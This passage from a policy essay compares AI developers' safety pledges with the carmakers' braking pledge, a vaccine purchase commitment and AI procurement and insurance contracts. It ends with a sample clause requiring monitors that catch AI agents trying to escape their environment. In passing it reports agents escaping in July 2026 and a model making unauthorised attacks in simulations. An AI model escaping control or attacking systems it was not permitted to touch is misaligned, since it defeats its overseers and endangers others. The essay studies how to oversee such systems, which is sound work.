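On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) compares the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted on its own.

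The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it thinks everyone should wait. It may have other reasons for starting with 14 days, such as trying the procedure out before extending it, and it may be asking for more in its proposed law than it expects to get. Still, the difference fits the developers' incentives. Each developer loses little business if they all delay together, but a leading company that delays alone for three months could lose most of its advantage.

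Amodei also doesn't want the law to become an excuse for doing less. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with all three points.

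Where there is no law, Amodei relies on what he calls a Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this would shrink a careful company's loss of 2, or even turn it into a gain, and each company would then have a reason to act without any pledge.

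Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that this leads other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. He also considers Anthropic's standard far too low, so a race towards it wouldn't be enough. Another limit is that recruits and customers can only reward what they notice. They may know that a company published a risk report, but hardly any could say whether its filters run on every hosting partner's platform.

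### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal on the day Amodei's second essay came out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

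As a yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. With N tokens in the passage:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability given to each token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. If better training raises the probability to 1/8, perplexity falls to 8. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below until they have met the condition. They would all have to measure it on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

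Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how a joint pledge might work, as proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Of the ideas in the 2026 round, this one comes closest to an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense.

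A trigger based on loss is also easier to check than one based on tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave up its old thresholds partly because nobody could tell whether a model had crossed them. Developers already calculate loss while they train a model, and they can forecast it, so a company would know well in advance that its next model was going to reach the limit and could start the required monitoring early.

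Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the measure used in the European and Californian laws, because it reflects gains in efficiency, at least those from the first stage of training. Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model, and some of those models advanced the frontier.

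Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss after pretraining, but models learn to solve scientific problems and write code during the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. He also considers the measure easy to game. For instance, a developer might leave out training material that resembles the test passages, which would worsen its score without making the model much less useful.

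His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since this would be the main way left to improve their models. OpenAI's summer pause concerned this stage of training, so the limit could make matters worse by speeding up the kind of progress that had just frightened the industry.

There is an estimate of how much progress would escape the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with published weights, using an index that combines many capability tests. Among models whose underlying perplexity was the same, scores rose 52% as fast over time as they did for the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading developers, then in a year under a fixed limit their models would still gain

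0.52 × 12 months ≈ 6 months

of ordinary progress. A limit could thus halve the speed of AI at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve their models through pretraining, they would put far more money into other methods, so the true reduction would probably be smaller. Even so, twice as much time to finish a safeguard would be valuable, provided that companies used it.

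The larger problem with OpenAI's proposal is that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what signing would require of a company today, though Pachocki's milestones could give the proposal some force if the developers ever agreed on numbers.

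OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Any agreement would have to remove the pressure to skip safeguards while letting companies compete on nearly everything else. Antitrust law may also be an obstacle, because competitors can break it by agreeing to hold back their products. That may be one reason to have each developer adopt the limits individually.

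The most concrete result so far is an exchange of data. Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in late November, although he said it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The two companies had no agreement to do this. OpenAI accepted a modest disadvantage, Anthropic could see that it had, and matching it required little sacrifice. Agreeing on a limit would be much harder, because a company that stops at the limit while its competitor secretly continues could lose far more than one that publishes a chart.

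### The Dumfries House Principles

The last pledge of the year came from Britain. King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and after two months of negotiation, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed ten principles in early December. According to LaCasse, the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment. It is unclear whether any of the principles are binding.

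Such a promise has no date or measurement, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. The principles may have some value as a public statement that employees and journalists can quote later, but a company could sign them without changing any safeguard or schedule.

| Pledge or proposal | Trigger | Required safeguard | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | General practices, such as tests before release | None; researchers later scored public disclosures |
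| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A date for the framework; for safeguards, a risk level that each company sets | Chosen by each company, which must stop if it proves inadequate | Anyone can see whether a framework exists; none for the safeguards |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Dates, added in December | Safety teams and internal controls | Outside evaluators and a board committee; no known penalty |
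| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | For the speed limit, a new frontier model | A wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps build the next one | Audits and embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | A limit on perplexity and other measures, with no number yet | Proof that people can still monitor the models | None named |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None | None specific | None known |

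Amodei's outline is the only entry with a specific trigger, a specific safeguard and a strong check, but it proposes a law that Congress has not passed. Among the pledges that companies have signed, the Joint Commitment has the best checks but is vague about what the evaluators should find. The companies could fix this without new legislation, for example by agreeing that a monitor will cover every test in which a model uses tools by a certain date, and having the evaluators publish the percentage of these tests that each company monitors. The car industry's pledge on automatic emergency braking similarly combined a deadline with published figures.

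## The carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking

In March 2016 twenty carmakers promised American regulators that automatic emergency braking (AEB) would be standard on nearly all their new light vehicles by September 2022. Together they made more than 99% of the light vehicles sold in the United States. Each carmaker reported every year what share of its vehicles had AEB, at least until it reached the target. With AI developers' pledges, outsiders can't tell how widely a company uses a safeguard.

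### A proven technology

An AEB system uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect that a car is about to hit something. It warns the driver, and if the driver does too little, it applies the brakes or adds force to the driver's braking. Simpler systems, called forward collision warning, only give the warning.

Research on AEB began in the 1990s, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. NHTSA began testing AEB in 2010 and decided in November 2015 to include it in its ratings for car buyers, starting with 2018 models.

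There was also evidence from real crashes. Carmakers often sold these systems as an option, so the same model was on the road with and without them. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle per year for the two versions, in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. The table shows how much less often the equipped cars ran into the car ahead.

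| System | All such crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Braking at up to 19 mph, no warning | 43% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Warning and braking | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

Comparing cars of the same model removes most differences between vehicles, but not between drivers. People who pay extra for a safety system may also drive more carefully, which would make the figures too high. A later study of General Motors vehicles found 43 to 68% fewer rear-end crashes, according to U.S. DOT's *Analytical Study Estimates 43 to 68 Percent Fewer Rear-End Crashes* (2021).

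The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, reported an early version of Cicchino's results on 28 January 2016, seven weeks before the pledge. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) estimated the reduction at about 40%. The carmakers therefore knew when they signed that the safeguard existed and worked.

### What the carmakers promised

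NHTSA and IIHS negotiated the pledge, whose terms appear in IIHS (2016). Each carmaker agreed to fit AEB to at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded. The deadline was the production year that began on 1 September 2022, so a carmaker could finish as late as August 2023. Vehicles with manual gearboxes got two more years, and pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds got three.

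The required performance was modest. A system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 would pass. Even that helps, because the energy of a crash depends on the square of the speed:

(15 / 25)² = 0.36

The slower crash has about a third of the energy. But the pledge required nothing at highway speeds and no ability to detect pedestrians.

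NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could, because it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a rule. IIHS expected the earlier adoption to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries, and later raised its estimates to 42,000 and 20,000. Even 42,000 crashes is less than 2% of the rear-end crashes in a single year, because new cars replace old ones slowly.

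### Adoption by maker

The first count covered vehicles built from September 2016 to August 2017. The table gives the percentage of each maker's vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds that had AEB meeting the pledge's terms. Each production year is labeled by the year it ended, and makers appear in the order they first reached 95%.

| Maker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
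| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
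| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
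| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

Across the industry, the share of vehicles with automatic emergency braking was below a third in 2017 and about half in 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. By 2022 it was roughly 90%. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) explains that supply problems caused Honda's dip that year.

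All twenty makers had met the target by August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (December 2023). If AEB counts as available from January 2016, when the crash results came out, the deployment lag for the slowest makers was about seven and a half years. By a similar measure, Anthropic's lag with its filters was 108 days. A carmaker usually adds equipment when it redesigns a model, and most cars already on the road never get it, whereas an AI company can deploy a filter for all its users at once.

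### How much the pledge contributed

NHTSA's three-year estimate compares the pledge with a rule, so it doesn't show what the carmakers would have done with neither. Many were clearly installing automatic emergency braking already. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so they had probably decided on most of the equipment in the 2017 count before they signed. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz were above 95% in that first count. The median maker went from 27% in 2017 to 53%, 82% and 95% in 2020, three years before it had to.

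Safety ratings also encouraged carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking (AEB). IIHS made good automatic braking a condition of its awards, and Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, gave extra points to cars that had it as standard. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) suggests that carmakers also increasingly understood that customers expected AEB on any new car. The ratings, unlike the pledge, can explain why many systems did much better than the pledge required and could detect pedestrians.

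The main evidence that the pledge sped up adoption comes from the carmakers that finished last. In 2022, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each had automatic emergency braking on between 70% and 75% of their vehicles, and Maserati had made no progress for a year. In the last production year the pledge allowed, all four rose to between 96% and 99%. Stellantis had gone from 43% to 96% the year before. These companies had been under pressure from customers and ratings for years, so it is unlikely that this pressure became decisive for all of them just as the deadline arrived.

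The deadline for heavier vehicles was three years later, which allows another comparison. In 2023 General Motors had AEB on 98% of its lighter vehicles but only 6% of those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. For Stellantis, the figures were 96% and 47%. Part of this gap has nothing to do with deadlines. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) points out that pickups tend to get safety technology later than other vehicles. Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, meanwhile, equipped all their heavier vehicles early. Still, General Motors and Stellantis, which had the largest gaps, had also been among the slowest to equip lighter vehicles. This suggests that they did little more than the pledge required.

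General Motors may have relied on a loophole. The pledge set no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a carmaker could meet it by equipping 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds with AEB. General Motors did this in 2023, when almost none of its heavier vehicles had AEB. Stellantis was the last to meet the final target, with AEB on all its heavier vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

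Ratings alone may not have been enough. NHTSA observed that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, and rear visibility systems reached only about 70% of vehicles while its ratings programme covered them. The comparison is rough because the features differ in price and in how long they were in the programme. But if AEB had also stopped near 70%, the pledge and its deadline would account for a good part of the remaining 30%. General Motors built 2.8 million vehicles in the first year of the count. At that volume, its final increase from 73% to 98% would put AEB on 700,000 more vehicles a year.

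The pledge therefore probably did little to speed up the ten carmakers that had finished by 2020, but sped up several of the others, perhaps by a year or more. It may also have delayed a binding rule. Consumer groups petitioned NHTSA for one in 2016, but the success of the voluntary programme made it look less urgent. NHTSA proposed its rule only in 2023, after Congress had ordered it to write one.

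### The binding rule of 2024

Critics had long said the pledge asked for too little. As early as the first count, Consumer Reports wanted AEB to work at highway speeds and detect pedestrians. NHTSA later agreed, noting that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge's tests did not cover.

The rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, applies to all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds and is much stricter:

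| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact, in daylight and in the dark |
| Needless braking | No requirement | Two tests |
| Share of vehicles | 95% | All |
| Legal force | None | Binding |

NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of about $354 million a year, mostly for better software.

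In 2023 it tested six new models from makers that had all met the pledge. With a stationary car ahead, only a Toyota Corolla avoided contact in every trial at up to 50 mph. A Mazda did so up to 37 mph. A Ford, a Hyundai and a Nissan hit the stationary car at 37 mph in at least some trials, and a BMW hit it once at about 6 mph. A maker could evidently meet the pledge and still sell a car that often failed at ordinary road speeds. The Corolla also avoided the pedestrian dummy at every speed tested. Its results suggest an ordinary car could come close to meeting the rule, although the Corolla still touched a braking car ahead in three of five trials at 50 mph.

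Carmakers objected that a no-contact standard was impracticable and would cause needless braking, and some asked for up to eight years to comply. NHTSA gave them about five. Their trade association then challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

The compliance date for major makers is still 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* calls this an extension, though the agency can't make it final until the public has had 60 days to comment. NHTSA says the technology has improved less than expected, and that early tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign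 group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the delay unnecessary. It also finds the decision confusing because the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

These dates make NHTSA's original estimate look cautious:

expected lead over a rule = 2025 − 2022 = 3 years

lead over the current rule = 2029 − 2022 = 7 years

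If NHTSA adopts its proposal, the lead will be nine years. But a rule written in 2016 would probably have required much less than the 2024 rule and could have taken effect sooner. The pledge was faster than the rule partly because good systems could already do what it required, whereas most systems still can't do what the rule requires. This suggests using a pledge to spread an AI safeguard that already works, but not expecting it to produce a better one.

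### What made the pledge checkable

Automatic emergency braking was stable enough to test. A system that slowed a car by 10 mph in 2016 would do the same in 2022, because nobody was trying to defeat it. But people learn to get past AI filters, so a filter that passes a test in January may fail by June. An AI pledge would need to require repeated tests against new attacks, with the same pass mark each time.

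The pledge's definition of AEB also mattered. Consumer Reports found that AEB was standard on 92% of Jaguar Land Rover's 2020 models, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), but the company's official figure was zero because none met the pledge's terms. An AI developer that says it "uses monitoring" has no comparable definition to meet.

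All the makers had the same deadline and no intermediate targets, which let slow companies wait. AI developers have more experience with dates than with the pledge's other features, since the Seoul commitments and the White House's Joint Commitment both set dates. Most safety frameworks tie their strongest safeguards to capability triggers, which are much harder for outsiders to check than dates.

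AI safeguards most clearly lack public yearly counts. The carmakers filed their figures in a public docket, and NHTSA and IIHS published them for each company, so anyone could see that Fiat Chrysler was at 14% in 2020 and Toyota at 97%. The carmakers supplied the numbers and vouched for their own systems' performance, but anyone could buy a car and test it. No AI developer regularly publishes the share of its traffic that passes through a filter or the share of its internal tests that a monitor covers, and outsiders would need access to the company's systems to check such figures.

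Finally, the regulator, NHTSA, had the legal authority to replace the pledge with mandatory standards. Consumer Reports warned in 2019 that such standards would be necessary if General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover continued to lag. In AI, the EU's AI Office can demand more from developers of the most capable models. In the US, state laws mostly enforce what the companies have written themselves, and no federal agency has powers over AI like those NHTSA has over cars.

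That threat matters more for AI because many AI safeguards, unlike AEB, don't protect the person who pays for them. NHTSA warned that ratings might not spread pedestrian detection as quickly, since it protects people outside the car. A filter against weapons advice likewise protects mostly people other than the customer, so developers can expect less demand from buyers than carmakers had for AEB.

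## Purchase, procurement and insurance contracts

A government, a cloud company or an insurer can use a contract to require an AI safeguard that ordinary customers wouldn't ask for, even before the safeguard exists. The contract states what the safeguard must achieve and who will test it. Once somebody builds a safeguard that passes, the developer has to install it or lose the payment, access or insurance cover that the contract offers. Such a clause is an availability trigger, and unlike the developer's own safety framework, it can't be changed by the developer alone.

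Economists have closely studied one large contract of this general kind, for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia.

### The vaccine commitment

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an "advance market commitment". It promised manufacturers a subsidised market for a pneumococcal vaccine suited to poor countries, where the disease was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was too expensive for these countries, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), a briefing from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

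Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the terms, which they helped to design. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, supervised the scheme from its launch in 2009. A company's vaccine had to meet a list of technical criteria, and the company had to sign a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. In return it got a share of the donors' money:

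share = (yearly doses promised ÷ 200 million) × $1.5 billion

In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, which gave each company

(30 ÷ 200) × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The donors paid an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so a company earned $7 a dose early on, when it most needed to recover the cost of its factory. Linking this money to promised supply was important because, with only a subsidy per dose, a single company with a small factory could have collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

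Nicaragua was the first country to introduce the vaccine with Gavi's funding, in December 2010, according to Gavi's *Advance market commitments promising solutions to global health challenges*. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had it and were receiving more than 160 million doses a year.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimated the commitment's effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but rotavirus vaccine had no advance commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in the 73 countries by coverage worldwide and followed the ratio from the year the vaccine was introduced. Coverage in the poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. Rotavirus vaccine also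 had worse shortages, which suggests that its makers expanded their factories more slowly.

The comparison is with one other vaccine, and the economists say they lack a valid counterfactual. Gavi's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016), an evaluation by the Boston Consulting Group, points out that pneumococcal vaccine also had a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization and other programmes to prepare countries for it. These probably account for part of the five years.

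### Faster supply, but not faster invention

When the donors chose pneumococcus, two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development. The 2016 evaluation found that the commitment had very little influence on research, and Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that it had sped up new products. The commitment did encourage manufacturers to sell their vaccines in multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped them supply more.

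The vaccines still lacked factories, and a buyer's promise can help get them built. Suppose a factory costs $300 million and each dose then costs $1 to make. The company will build it only if it expects a price that covers both costs. But once the factory is built, a powerful buyer can offer $1.10 a dose, and the company will accept because an idle factory earns nothing. A company that foresees this will build a small factory or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a buyer can solve it by committing to a price before the company builds.

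The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether such a promise can produce an invention. The original proposal was for diseases such as malaria, for which no vaccine was close, and its supporters still think that distant targets might bring larger benefits. But commitments for distant targets would need different terms. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

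Critics think the donors paid too much. MSF calculates that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, which had begun developing their vaccines before the scheme existed. Both built only enough capacity for their contracts, and between 2012 and 2014 shortages of up to 29 million doses delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. A cheaper competitor, the Serum Institute of India, won its first contract only in June 2020. It charged $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

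The economists reply that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, because a company that refuses leaves children without a vaccine. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that companies would refuse the lower price. This is a good reason to have been generous in 2009. But Pfizer and GSK later kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start. The critics are also right that some of the vaccine's spread might have happened anyway. Gavi's final evaluation credits the commitment with speeding up the spread, but says demand could plausibly have been high without the commitment.

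For a buyer of AI safeguards, this means an advance contract is most likely to help when a safeguard nearly works and somebody still has to pay to deploy it at scale. The contract should reward how widely a company uses the safeguard.

### What governments ask for when they buy AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, introduced a standard clause for AI contracts in October 2026. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and it overrides the seller's terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

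Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model's safety, among other things, and "suspend use of the LLM at any time". A contractor must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, which might discourage it from quietly removing a safeguard. But Will mentions no score that a model has to reach and no duty to add a safeguard when a better one appears.

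An earlier draft came closer to binding contractors to future requirements. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in March, would have required contractors to implement, on request and "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives the White House budget office issued during the contract. If that office had later required monitors on AI agents, existing contractors would have had to add them. But the trigger would have been a government order, so a finished safeguard could still have gone unused for years. It is unclear whether the final clause kept this duty.

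The June draft required "continuous improvement processes" for detecting bias, illegal content and other problems, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A contractor could satisfy wording like this with small changes, since it doesn't specify how much detection must improve or by when.

### Hosting and insurance

Cloud companies that host AI models could also refuse to carry any model whose developer had not installed a monitor of a certain quality within six months of one becoming available. It is not established whether any private hosting agreement sets this condition. In 2023, Anthropic instead promised to hold its distribution partners to its own safety measures.

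Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with more than 50 requirements on subjects such as safety, security and privacy. A company that passes gets a certificate and can buy insurance. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" to get certified. The first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. It covers leaked data, unauthorised advice and false answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

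This arrangement could work as an availability trigger. AIUC retests certified agents every quarter and requires a full audit every year. If it added a new kind of monitor to the standard, certified companies would presumably have to install it by their next audit or lose the certificate.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser doubts that the certificate is strict enough. He notes that the customer chooses the auditor and which of its agents to certify, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This does give AIUC a reason to be strict, but a weaker one if the policy excludes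 the most expensive accidents or if claims arrive years later.

Such policies also put little pressure on frontier developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at AIUC, finds that most insurance for AI agents is still "silent", meaning that older policies cover the risk without mentioning or pricing it. The report suggests that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, encourage certain standards, possibly as a minimum condition for cover. But it also suggests excluding losses that start with a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model, because three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments and one fault could produce claims from many businesses at once. An insurer that follows this advice has much less reason to inspect the developer than to inspect the businesses that use its model.

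For catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, Trout and colleagues propose other institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Members of this mutual, which is still only a proposal, would pay for one another's losses, so each would have a financial reason to demand good safeguards from the rest.

### No known contract for a future safeguard

No known contract obliges a frontier developer to adopt a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The GSA's terms, Anthropic's promise about its partners and AIUC-1 do not go that far. Defence contracts, cloud agreements and legal settlements might contain such a duty, but their terms are often confidential, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none exists.

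There is also no known advance market commitment for AI safety tools. The closest proposal, described in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is for frontier companies to contribute to a common fund that would pay outsiders to assess models. The fund wouldn't promise to buy anything that met a standard.

A purchase commitment could help protect an independent company that builds monitors from the hold-up problem. The company would have only a few large customers, and they could bargain the price down once it had spent money on development. But the leading developers mostly build their own safeguards, and OpenAI already had a working monitor when its agents escaped in July 2026. Donors would do better to copy the vaccine formula for these developers and pay each one according to the share of its traffic and internal tests that a qualifying monitor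 covers. The payments might have to be very large to interest the richest companies, so donors might achieve more by paying smaller developers or funding free shared tools.

### A sample clause

A large buyer could ask a developer to sign something like this. The numbers are only examples.

1. A monitor meets the standard if it catches at least 1,900 of 2,000 test attempts by an AI agent to break out of its permitted environment, interrupts no more than 20 of 20,000 harmless tasks, and adds no more than 5% to the computing power that the agent uses.
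2. The buyer and the developer will choose an independent tester together, and the buyer will pay. The tester will examine any monitor that the buyer, the developer or the monitor's maker submits. It will write new attempts for each test, show them to both sides afterwards, and repeat the test every six months.
3. Within 180 days of the first pass, the developer will run that monitor, or any other that has passed, on all the work its agents do for the buyer and on all its own tests of the same models.
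4. If the developer misses the deadline, the buyer will give written notice. If the monitor is still not running 30 days later, the buyer will pay half price until it is. After six months at half price, the buyer may cancel, and the developer will pay the cost of switching to another supplier, up to 25% of a year's fees.

Terms that sellers have already seen may be easier to negotiate. The notice period in the last item resembles one in the GSA's June draft, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the GSA's version among the protections for contractors. The final GSA clause caps a contractor's liability for shutdown costs at 25% of the affected order.

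#### Disputes over the standard

The standard here is a number, unlike the EU's "state of the art", but the test still has to be large. A monitor with a true catch rate of 94% would pass a test that requires catching 190 out of 200 attempts about one time in three, by luck. If the test required 1,900 out of 2,000, the same monitor would pass about 3% of the time.

A larger test doesn't show whether the attempts resemble what agents do in practice. OpenAI's Astra model never attacked the surrounding systems in the company's own test, yet made unauthorised attacks in the British government's simulations. The developer could therefore object that a monitor passed only because the attempts were too easy, and that the developer shouldn't have to install a useless monitor. The clause can make the tester's decision final, so that the 180 days run even while the developer disputes the result.

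The deadline may also be unfair. If a competitor's monitor passes and the competitor won't sell it, the developer has to build an equivalent in six months, and nobody can know beforehand whether that is possible. The buyer could allow one extension if the tester agrees that the work is under way.

#### Gaming the test

The monitor's maker would want to game the test so that its product passes, and the developer would want to game it so that the product fails. If an inadequate monitor has a 3% chance of passing by luck, a maker that submits it 20 times has nearly a half chance of at least one pass, so the tester should refuse to repeat a test until the product has changed. The maker could also train its monitor on the test, which is why the clause requires new attempts every time. The GSA's March draft dealt with this by letting the government keep its benchmarks secret, but then a contractor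 that fails can't check the result.

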